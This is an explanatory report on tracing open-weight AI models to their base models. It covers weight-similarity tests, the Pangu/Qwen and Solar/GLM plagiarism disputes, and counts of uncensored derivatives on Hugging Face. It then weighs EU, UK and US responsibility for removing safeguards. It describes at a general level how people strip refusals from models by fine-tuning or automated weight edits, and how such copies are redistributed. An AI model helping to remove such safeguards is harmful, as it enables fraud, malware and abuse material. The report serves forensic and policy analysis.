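Suppose a hosting company hands over the nameless chatbot's files and a weight test matches them to the large company's model. The investigator could then report that the chatbot "comes from" that model, but that phrase can express claims of very different strength.

| Claim | What it means for the chatbot | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | It resembles the company's models | A score well above those of unrelated models |
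| Common ancestor | It shares trained weights with the company's model | A weight match too close for separate training runs |
| Direct descent | One of the two came from the other, rather than both from a third model | Comparison with every plausible relative |
| Direction | The chatbot came from the company's model, and not the reverse | Dates, training records or a third model to compare with |
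| Named party | The hobbyist removed the safeguards | Upload histories, account records or testimony |

Two models may resemble each other only because they share a developer and a recipe, as Qwen models of different sizes do. Even a clear match between weights can come from shared random starting values alone. In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Ruichong Zhang (2025) trained four small models from two random seeds on two different collections of text. His test, MDIR, matched the models that shared a seed, even though they were trained on different text, but not those that shared only the text. This mostly matters when one developer trained both models, since outsiders would rarely start from the same values by accident.

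### Which model came first

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if the chatbot has a similarity of 0.998 to the company's model, the company's model has the same similarity to the chatbot. Zhang notes that MDIR cannot show which model is the copy, and that an investigator has to establish this with other evidence, mainly about timing.

CENTRIS does the same for code by looking up which project contained a shared function first. The equivalent for models is the date each set of weights became public. These dates can mislead too, because a partner with early access could publish a fine-tune before the developer releases the base model, and a repository may be older than the files now in it. Considering who could have obtained which weights also helps. A hobbyist can download a large company's public model, but the company is unlikely to have had the hobbyist's unpublished one.

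In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues proposed a way to infer direction from the weights themselves, called Model Tree Heritage Recovery. It relies on outliers, the few weights that are much larger than the rest. As training continues, outliers tend to become steadily more common or steadily less common. The method tracks this with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (w − mean)⁴ / (average of (w − mean)²)²

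Kurtosis uses fourth powers, so large weights have most of the influence on it. The numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a kurtosis of 1.7, and changing the outer two to −4 and 4 raises it to 2.2. Broad pretraining and fine-tuning move the score in opposite directions, so the user has to know which kind of training separates the models.

Suppose that fine-tuning lowers the score, and that three related models score 5.0 (A), 4.6 (B) and 4.3 (C). A is then probably the oldest and C the youngest. The method also measures how far apart the weights are. If the distances are 2 between A and B, 3 between B and C, and 4 between A and C, there are two candidate histories:

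```
A → B → C              2 + 3 = 5
A → B and A → C        2 + 4 = 6
```

The method penalizes arrows that go against the trend in kurtosis. It selects the lower total, so it outputs a chain. Horwitz and colleagues used this method to reconstruct family trees for Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion.

A merged model has more than one parent, so it doesn't fit in a tree that gives each model only one. Removing safeguards may also change the weights too little to move the kurtosis reliably, and quantisation changes them without any training. When Horwitz and other colleagues mapped a large part of Hugging Face in 2025, they added upload dates and the observation that quantised copies rarely have descendants as evidence. The assumption about quantised copies could fail for an account like Unsloth, whose quantised models many people fine-tune. The lineage test by Shang and colleagues gives scores that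 fall with each generation, but it needs the weights from which the parent's training began.

If the investigator has an authentic original, simple geometry can also suggest which of two modified models came first. Suppose the hobbyist's edit moved the weights by 2 units, and quantisation then moved them by 1 unit in an unrelated direction. Using the modelDNA method for working out merges, the investigator would find 100% of the hobbyist's change in the quantised copy, but only 80% of the copy's change in the hobbyist's model (4/5, since the copy's squared distance from the original is 2² + 1² = 5). This suggests that the hobbyist's model came first. But two people who independently remove the same refusals from the same model may make similar edits, so a large shared change would not rule out siblings.

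### Searching millions of models

A developer might want to find every derivative of its model on Hugging Face, which lists over three million models. Suppose it has a test that wrongly matches only 0.1% of unrelated models and detects 95% of real derivatives. If the base model has 500 real derivatives, the search gives:

```
real derivatives found    500 × 0.95         =   475
unrelated models flagged  2,999,500 × 0.001  ≈ 3,000
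share of flags correct    475 / 3,475        ≈   14%
```

About six flags in seven would be wrong, even though the test correctly rules out 99.9% of unrelated models. The share of wrong flags depends heavily on how many derivatives exist. For a family with 170,000 derivatives, the same test would flag roughly 161,500 of them and 2,800 unrelated models, so 98% of its flags would be correct.

A match is stronger evidence for the investigator with one chatbot than for the developer searching the whole site, because comparing the chatbot with 150 unrelated base models at the same error rate would produce 0.15 false matches on average. It is stronger still if the investigator already suspected that base model for other reasons.

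An error rate of 0.1% is also hard to demonstrate. If a test makes no false matches in n independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. AWM made none on 90 unrelated pairs, so its true rate could be as high as about 3.3%. At that rate, a search of three million models would produce about 100,000 false matches. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes around 3,000 unrelated pairs with no false matches, and more if the same few models keep appearing in them.

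### Adding a second test

Suppose the developer then runs a second test on the 3,475 flagged models, one that also detects 95% of real derivatives but wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models. How much the second test helps depends on whether it gets the same models wrong as the first.

| | Real derivatives left | Unrelated models left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 475 | 3,000 | 14% |
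| Second test, with independent errors | 451 | 30 | 94% |
| Second test, repeating half the first test's false matches | 451 | 1,515 | 23% |

In the last row, the second test still wrongly matches about 1% of unrelated models overall. Its error rate is much higher on the unrelated models that reach it after a false match on the first test, because whatever caused the first false match often causes another.

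Tests of the same kind are the most likely to repeat each other's mistakes. The Nikolić tester and Stemma both compare answers, so both could wrongly match models that two developers trained on nearly the same text. Two weight tests may both match models that share only a random seed. Combining a weight test with an answer test avoids some of these problems, but it doesn't help if the investigator's copy of the base model is mislabelled, because every test will then compare the chatbot with the wrong model.

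### Pangu and Qwen

On 4 July 2025, a group called HonestAGI published an analysis alleging that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means building a larger model from copied parts of a smaller one. Pangu has 72 billion weights and is a mixture of experts, a design with many feed-forward blocks, of which the model uses only a few for each token. Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported on the Chinese business news site TMTPost that the analysis's unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica.

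In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) test whether models are related by comparing how widely their attention weights spread around the average. They compute the standard deviation of the weights in four attention matrices in each layer, which gives four curves per model with one point per layer. They then put the curves on a common scale and correlate them with the matching curves from another model. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most other pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

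That is a striking outlier, but the statistic is crude. It reduces a matrix with millions of entries to one number, so each curve has only a few dozen points. Neighbouring layers also tend to be alike, which makes the curves smooth, and smooth curves correlate easily. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 have a correlation of 0.96 simply because both rise. Correlations within the Qwen family reached about 0.9, although many of those models were trained separately, at different sizes. The group also found that some documented derivatives kept their parents' curves, but this does not show how often unrelated models have similar ones, and twelve models are far too few to estimate that.

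Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. The lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that the original analysis had since disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. The accusers had also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's published code. The notice suggests Huawei reused some code, which is common and often permitted, but it is only weak evidence that Huawei copied the weights.

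Ruichong Zhang criticised existing tests, including HonestAGI's, because they give no valid p-value and cannot reconstruct how one model's weights correspond to another's. He added that some may match models merely because the models were trained on similar data. His own test, MDIR, nevertheless supported the accusation. Like AWM, MDIR matches up the internal dimensions of two models through their embedding tables, using only the tokens in both models' vocabularies. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B share 101,486 of these tokens. MDIR then finds the rotation that best turns one table into the other.

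For unrelated models, that rotation should look random. If one model inherited the other's table, the rotation should do little more than pair each dimension with its counterpart. MDIR finds the best one-to-one pairing and adds up its strength, c, which can be at most n, the number of dimensions. The p-value is then roughly at most

p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2)

The factor n! corrects for the number of possible pairings, since the method picks the best one. With the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen2.5-14B, c has to exceed about 278 before the result is evidence of a match. For Pangu, c was 3,862, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻³²²²³⁷³.

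That number is only approximate. Zhang warns that rounding errors could halve c in an unlucky case, though the same formula would still give a p-value of about 10⁻⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Coincidence is not a serious explanation for a p-value that small, and the remaining doubts concern the files and the test's assumptions. MDIR found no significant link between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, so it doesn't match every pair of large models. Pangu also matched in the attention matrices and feed-forward blocks, which a shared vocabulary would not explain.

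The match is strong evidence that Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B share trained weights. Which model was derived from the other has to be inferred from the dates. Pangu came out about nine months after Qwen2.5-14B, whose weights anyone could download, and there is no sign that Alibaba had access to an unreleased Pangu. On this evidence, Huawei's denial is hard to believe. The test does not show whether the starting point was Qwen2.5-14B itself or a close derivative, or who at Huawei decided to use it.

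### Solar Open and GLM

A second public accusation, six months later, collapsed within three days. South Korea's government was running a competition for national AI models, which the teams had to train from scratch. On 1 January 2026 Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's entry, Solar Open 100B, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* (2026) put the reported similarity at 96.8% in some parts of the model, namely the LayerNorm weights, which adjust the scale of each internal dimension.

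These weights are mostly positive and often close together, which makes cosine similarity misleading. Here are two invented sets:

```
model A     0.9   1.1   1.0
model B     1.1   1.0   0.9
```

The two lists have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because both point in roughly the direction (1, 1, 1). Subtracting each list's average leaves (−0.1, 0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), whose cosine similarity is −0.5. This second measure, the Pearson correlation, shows that the two patterns are not similar.

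Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* repeated the comparison with this correction. It added INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's separately developed Phi-3.5-MoE. The table shows the most similar layer for each pair.

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
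| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

One control model would have prevented the accusation, since Phi resembled GLM as much as Solar did. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM, in case somebody had shifted the layers, and found no correlation. It notes that LayerNorm weights make up less than 0.0002% of the model and are not enough on their own to establish whether Solar was derived from GLM. The near-zero correlation is good evidence against an ordinary fine-tune, but it would not rule out a derived model whose LayerNorm weights somebody had replaced.

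Upstage had better evidence. At a public session streamed live on YouTube on 2 January, it disclosed the model's whole training record. Ko apologised the next day. A record of training from random weights to the finished model addresses the accusation directly, whereas a low similarity score only fails to support it. Huawei could answer the case against Pangu in the same way. Upstage had also reused open-source code, as Huawei apparently had, and Digital Today reported that Upstage corrected the licence notice. Similar leftover notices were therefore found in one case where the weights match and one where they apparently do not.

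Another entry in the competition, Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, still showed a close match after the correction. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reported that its image-processing part had a cosine similarity above 99.5% to the same part of a Qwen model, and a Pearson correlation above 98.9%. That points to shared weights in that component, but it doesn't show that the language part of Naver's model came from Qwen.

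### Qwen's neighbours in the Nemotron family

In a joint Cisco and VAIL study in August 2026, Chang and colleagues asked the broader question of whether a base model's family stays detectable after another company retrains and renames the model. NVIDIA's Nemotron models are a good test because NVIDIA documents which ones started from Qwen, Llama or its own weights. The study used two methods. Cisco's kit compares weights, while VAIL's method runs each model on fixed text and derives a fingerprint from the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

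For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed its nearest neighbours in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models. Dividing that share by Qwen's share of the whole catalogue gives the enrichment. For the Nemotron models built on Qwen:

```
Cisco (15 nearest of 184 models)      20.9% / 12.0% = 1.74
VAIL  (100 nearest of 1,159 models)   28.1% / 14.9% = 1.89
```

The 95% confidence intervals, 1.46 to 2.02 and 1.53 to 2.24, are both well above 1, the value expected if Qwen models were no more common among the neighbours than in the catalogue. Google's and Meta's models, which have no documented Qwen weights, showed no such excess. Their enrichment for Qwen ranged from 0.15 to 1.00. The three groups of Nemotron models also came out in the expected order:

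| Starting weights | Qwen share, Cisco: average | Cisco: range | Qwen share, VAIL: average | VAIL: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 7–33% | 28.1% | 0–54% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 7–33% | 20.4% | 1–38% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 0% | 3.9% | 0–18% |

To check whether this order could be due to chance, Chang and colleagues shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. No shuffle produced as strong an ordering as the real labels with Cisco's data, and only one did with VAIL's. The agreement is useful because the methods examine different things and are less likely to share a mistake than two weight tests would be. Both results still depend on NVIDIA's documentation for the labels. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because several of the models are close variants of one another.

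The neighbour counts in the study vary too much to establish which base a single model came from. With Cisco's method, Nemotron models built on Qwen had an average of about three Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbours, while those built on NVIDIA's own weights had just under two. But both groups ranged from one to five, so an undocumented Nemotron with three Qwen neighbours could belong to either. With VAIL's method, at least one model built on Qwen had no Qwen models among its 100 nearest neighbours.

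NVIDIA's own models also had 1.37 times as many Qwen neighbours as expected under VAIL's method, but only 0.99 times as many under Cisco's. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training text, which could make a model answer like Qwen without inheriting its weights. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation but cannot distinguish it from chance or differences between the catalogues. Cisco therefore recommends using fingerprints to decide which models to investigate further, and does not treat a match as proof of descent.

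## Who answers for a traced derivative

Suppose the weight tests have traced the nameless chatbot to the large company's model. The match has different consequences for each of the five parties that may have been involved: the base developer, the modifier who removed the safeguards, the redistributor who repackaged the result, the platform that hosted the files, and the deployer who runs the chatbot.

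### The supply chain in numbers

The AI security company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). The search returned 17,727 repositories, and a language model judged that 12,360 of them were related to removing safeguards.

| Kind of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
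| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets | 178 |

Each original has an average of 2.4 compressed copies, and three accounts published 52% of the copies. Modification is much less concentrated. At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Only 24% of these accounts also redistributed compressed copies. Modifying models has also become easier. After an automated tool appeared in November 2025, output rose from about 89 new originals a month to about 338.

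10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, a quarter, as malicious by design, such as tools for fraud or generating malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. All these numbers are rough, because a language model did the sorting, no human checked it, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate.

Other counts use different definitions. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) followed declared links between models and datasets on Hugging Face and found 11,598 uncensored models among 17,104. All 84 models in a random sample they checked were uncensored, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.6%. However, their total is not a count of uncensored derivatives, because they count any model without safeguards, including some that never had any, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1,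 which has 19 million downloads. 10a Labs cites a third study, in which Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

Most of these publishers are open about the base model. 10a Labs failed to establish where the base model came from in only 6.3% of cases, whereas about three-quarters of all Hugging Face repositories declare no base. People looking for an uncensored model often want a version of a particular one, so naming it attracts users. Some companies also name their base model. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto start-up that sells a model with many of the usual safeguards removed and names GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as its base.

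The 6.3% figure is probably too low for uncensored models in general, because 10a Labs searched mainly by keyword and would have missed publishers who don't advertise that they removed safeguards. Still, for most of the repositories it found, a lineage test would only confirm what the publisher already disclosed. Tracing is most useful when a service hides which model it uses, someone relabels a copy, or a mirror has lost the original description. These cases are common enough to matter. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications running on uncensored models, and found that 33% of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms.

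### The base developer

A match shows that the chatbot runs on weights the large company trained, but not that the company did anything wrong. To show wrongdoing, an investigator would need evidence from the time of release, such as what the company knew about how easily people could remove the safeguards, what it tested, and which precautions it considered and rejected.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, but models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The July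 2026 amendments to the Act did not suspend or postpone these duties, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe.

None of this makes the developer answerable for every later misuse. The Act's stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, and they can show compliance by signing a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signatories commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks. They also commit to taking into account how they release the model. For an open-weight release, this seems to mean planning for people who will try to remove the refusals.

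Most uncensored derivatives come from models too small for these stricter duties. In the 10a Labs data, the most popular sizes were 3 to 8 billion weights, which made up 41% of entries. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

That is about a fourteenth of the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk, but only if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

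### The modifier

A match to the base model does almost nothing to identify who removed the safeguards, because anyone who downloaded the base could have done it. Matching the chatbot to a known uncensored copy would narrow the search considerably. Ordinary similarity scores can't distinguish between these copies, because every uncensored derivative of the same base scores close to 1 against every other. The investigator has to subtract the base model's weights from each model and compare only the changes.

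Here are some invented changes to three weights, in thousandths:

| Model | Change from the base | Cosine similarity to the chatbot's change |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | +4, −2, +2 | 1.00 |
| The hobbyist's upload | +4, −2, +1 | 0.98 |
| Another person's uncensored copy | +3, −3, +1 | 0.94 |
| A harmless fine-tune | −1, +1, +3 | 0.00 |

The chatbot is closest to the hobbyist's upload, but the other person's copy is also close, because both people set out to remove the same refusals. A score of 0.98 therefore means little until the investigator has compared the chatbot with other uncensored copies of the same base. Those copies, rather than unrelated models, are the right controls, and the best ones would be made with the same tool. According to 10a Labs, a single tool accounted for 54% of new uncensored originals in early 2026, so many independent edits may look alike. How alike they are is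 an open question, which researchers could settle with public models and fairly little work.

Quantisation makes the comparison harder. In the earlier illustration, removing the safeguards changed the weights by 2% of their size, while the four-bit copy of Mistral-7B differed from the original by about 6.3%. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the edit, the change in the chatbot's quantised file would have a cosine similarity to the hobbyist's edit of only

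2 / √(2² + 6.3²) ≈ 0.30

Across billions of weights, a score of 0.30 is still far too high to be a coincidence. But a copy made independently with the same tool might score 0.28, and the investigator would need well-chosen controls to tell the two apart.

An exact match would be much better evidence. The investigator could quantise the hobbyist's upload with the same software and settings, then check whether the result is byte-for-byte identical to the chatbot's file. If it is, the chatbot almost certainly runs on the hobbyist's version or a copy of it. Even then, the match identifies only a file and the account that published it. Somebody else may have made the file and shared it earlier, and connecting the account to a person takes login records, payment details or testimony.

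### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Even if the investigator finds the hobbyist, EU law may impose few obligations on them. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute is an "indicative criterion" for such a change, though people often describe it as a fixed rule. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

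Fine-tuning to remove refusals comes nowhere near a third. Suppose the hobbyist fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens:

```
original training   6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion   = 7.2 × 10²³
one third of that                                 = 2.4 × 10²³
fine-tune           6 × 8 billion × 10 million    = 4.8 × 10¹⁷

fine-tune / original training   ≈ 0.00000067
```

The fine-tune used about two-thirds of a millionth of the original compute. To cross the threshold, the hobbyist would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, 500,000 times as many as in the fine-tune. Editing the weights directly can take even less compute.

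If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the European Commission applies a fixed threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, which is still about 70,000 times what the hobbyist used. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of 10²⁵.

The threshold also excludes some very large changes. Code Llama's further training changed Llama 2's weights by at least 85% of their size, but it used only 500 billion tokens, a quarter of the two trillion used to pretrain Llama 2. Compute may be a reasonable guide to how much new capability a modifier has added, but it is a poor guide to how much safety they have removed.

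A regulator could instead use the wording of the underlying test to argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of the compute used. But according to the Commission's FAQ, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, above the one-third compute threshold, so a hobbyist would have a strong counterargument. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that its approach may change.

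Becoming a provider would not be very burdensome in most cases. A modifier above the threshold has to document only the modification and the data used for it, and the copyright duties are limited in the same way. However, a modifier of a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission. Placing a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, though not payment, and it is debatable whether a hobbyist who uploads a file for fun is engaged in one.

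### What the licence adds

A match also shows which licence came with the weights, and the terms vary widely between base models. Meta's licence for recent Llama models requires anyone who distributes a derivative to put "Llama" at the start of its name, include a copy of the licence and follow a policy that prohibits many harmful uses. Since Llama 3.2, that policy has also prohibited users from circumventing or removing safety measures. If the chatbot runs on a recent Llama model, the hobbyist has probably broken the terms by removing the refusals, and the third account may also have broken them by changing the name.

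The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences let people use a model for any purpose and give it any name, as long as they keep the required notices and, under Apache 2.0, mark the files they change. Somebody who strips the safeguards from an Apache-licensed Qwen model does not breach the licence if they meet these conditions.

To prove a breach of licence, the developer needs to know the exact release, because terms vary between versions of the same family. A weight test that only identifies the family may not be enough. A permissive label on a later derivative doesn't settle which terms apply, since somebody may have changed the licence along the way. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights at all. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it, which might not include a deployer who got the file from a mirror.

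Breaches seem to be common. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5% of the open uncensored models behind the web applications they studied were being used in breach of their licences. Longpre and colleagues report that fully open licences have lost share of downloads, mainly to licences with use policies. But a licence is a private agreement, so a regulator can't enforce Meta's terms, and Meta may not think a hobbyist is worth suing.

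In the EU, a developer who forbids harmful uses of a model may also lose an exemption from some documentation duties. The AI Act grants this exemption to providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it.

### The redistributor

The most useful match for a redistributor is between their file and the original uncensored model. It can show that they copied a model someone else had modified and didn't remove the safeguards themselves, but not whether they knew what they were distributing.

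The account's other activity is better evidence of knowledge. One of the three largest redistributors in the 10a Labs study picked models whose names or descriptions contained keywords for uncensored content. Another converted models of every kind in bulk, and only a small share were uncensored. 10a Labs puts that share at 6%, but its own counts (364 out of more than 26,000) give less than 1.5%. A court might reasonably treat these two accounts differently even if they had published the same file.

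The EU AI Act's duties for AI models mostly don't apply to redistributors. They fall on whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and first makes it available on the EU market. A site that only mirrors a model does neither, and quantising a model uses so little compute that it is unlikely to count as developing a new one. Licence terms are a more direct way to hold redistributors responsible, since many of their conditions cover distribution.

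### The hosting platform

According to the European Commission, someone who develops a model and uploads it to another company's repository is the model's provider. Hugging Face therefore doesn't take on a provider's duties by hosting the hobbyist's file. Under the EU's separate Digital Services Act, a host can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and fails to act. But an uncensored chatbot model is not usually illegal in itself, so matching one to its base model would rarely be enough to oblige a platform to delete it.

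Platforms can set their own stricter rules. Lin and colleagues report that uncensored models violate Hugging Face's content policy, but that the company acts only when users report them. Thousands of models are openly labelled as uncensored, which suggests either that few people report them or that the policy is narrower in practice than this description implies.

Deleting models has limited effect once others have copied them. After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three large redistribution accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with 936 compressed models. 10a Labs doesn't explain whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account, but reports that copies persist elsewhere. Other people had made roughly 1,800 compressed copies of one modifier's 192 original models, so deleting the originals would leave most of the supply in place.

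10a Labs calls redistribution the narrowest point in the chain, because changes at a few accounts would affect many copies. That may overstate how much a platform could achieve there. Quantising a model takes little skill or money, and if the big accounts vanished, others could take over the work using the originals or the remaining copies. A platform would achieve more by removing the originals and the copies at the same time.

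Tracing could help a platform enforce a removal it has already decided on. Hashes would catch exact re-uploads, and weight comparisons would catch altered ones. The platform would have to compare each upload with both the removed derivative and its base, since a match to the base alone would also flag every harmless fine-tune. A person should then review the flags to reduce the risk of false accusations.

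### The deployer

The deployer is the easiest party to hold to account because it chose to offer the chatbot and can still switch it off. The chatbot's answers are enough to show that it refuses nothing, without a lineage test. A lineage match helps to establish what the deployer knew. If the files are identical to an upload with "uncensored" in its title, the deployer can hardly claim to have expected a model with ordinary safeguards. If they match a relabelled mirror whose description mentioned no changes, the claim is more believable, at least until somebody complained. Download records, internal messages and advertisements would help to settle the question.

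A company that builds a model into a service and offers it in the EU may count as the provider of that AI system, with duties separate from those of the model's developer. For an ordinary chatbot, these duties are fairly light. The main one is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and the deployer doesn't have to tell them which model it uses.

The identity of the base model changes who has the model duties in one situation. If the base developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use, the European Commission treats a company that builds the model into a service for the EU market as the model's provider. A match could therefore move these duties from the developer to that company, if the investigator can also find the terms in force at release.

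Some deployers commission the modification themselves. 10a Labs describes a commercial AI service that had a well-known modifier make an uncensored version of a Mistral model, which other people then repackaged 73 times. The Act's definition of a provider includes anyone who has a model developed and markets it under their own name, so a company that orders such work could be responsible for the duties that arise from it. Contracts and invoices would be far better evidence of who ordered the work than the model's weights.

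### Laws against particular outputs

Most of the rules above depend on how somebody made or licensed a model. Newer European and British laws focus on what the model can produce, and are more likely to apply to someone who modifies it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

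The ban on supplying such a system applies if either producing the material is the system's intended purpose, or the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. People who use a system are liable only if they use it to make the material. No compute threshold applies, so somebody who adapts an image generator for this purpose and markets it could be liable even if they did very little training.

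The base developer's responsibility depends largely on what counts as a significant technical modification. Removing safeguards changes the weights, which sounds significant, but an automated tool may do it in a single step. Under the amendment's preamble, which mentions open-source releases, corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system. That suggests legislators did not expect a developer to control downloaded copies, but no court has yet had time to interpret the wording.

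Britain addresses modifiers and redistributors more directly. Section 72 of its Crime and Policing Act 2026, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing for creating such images. "Adapt" describes what a modifier does and "supply" what a redistributor does, so neither could escape liability by pointing to the original developer. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. In July 2026, the official text still listed the section as prospective, meaning it had not yet taken effect.

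A companion offence covers tools for making fake intimate images. Its definition includes "information in electronic form", according to *Online Safety*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, and this seems to cover a file of weights. According to the guide, the government could also extend existing online safety duties to AI services. For now, neither offence would cover a chatbot merely because it answers every question in text.

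The United States appears to have no federal statute aimed specifically at removing a model's safeguards. Laws against fraud, hacking and abuse material still apply to people who use a model to commit those crimes. The government has used export controls on AI models, but these work best when a company hosts its own models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) gives the example of a June 2026 order that required a licence before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Nobody can switch off published weights this way, and Khawam argues that controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints.

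Constitutional law may limit what Congress or the states can do. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. If courts treated weights as speech, a rule against publishing modified models would be harder to defend than a rule against using them to commit fraud.

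### Whether developers should answer for removed safeguards

The first argument for holding base developers responsible is that anyone releasing a popular open-weight model in 2026 knows uncensored versions will follow, probably within days or weeks. The developer is also usually the only party in the chain with a known address, substantial money and control over the original release. A hobbyist can't compensate many victims, and a hidden service may disappear. If the developer doesn't have to pay for any of the harm, it has less reason to spend money making safeguards hard to remove.

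*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. A developer could run that test before release and withhold the weights if the result is bad. It could also filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes as a more robust protection. The European Commission's reasoning about modifiers gives some indirect support to holding the original developer responsible. The Commission shifts duties to people who make very large modifications partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee the effect on systemic risk. That reason doesn't apply to removing refusals, which is a small, cheap and entirely predictable modification.

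Opponents reply that foreseeing a crime is different from committing it. The modifier deliberately removes the developer's safeguards, the deployer deliberately offers the modified model, and a user then decides to do harm. The law doesn't usually hold toolmakers responsible for every foreseeable misuse of a tool. The developer also can't stop misuse it learns about after publishing the weights.

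There is also the practical objection that if no available safeguard reliably survives modification, the only sure way to avoid liability is to publish nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature. Publishing nothing would sacrifice real benefits. The Singapore document credits open-weight models with distributing power, reducing single points of failure and making safety research easier. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that most of the AI industry backed an open letter, organised by Nvidia, against limiting such models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. Companies on both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

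Liability in one country might also just change which base models people modify. Chinese models made up 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes the shift to modifiers using whatever good models are easy to get. A rule that discouraged American or European developers from releasing weights could leave the supply of uncensored models largely unchanged.

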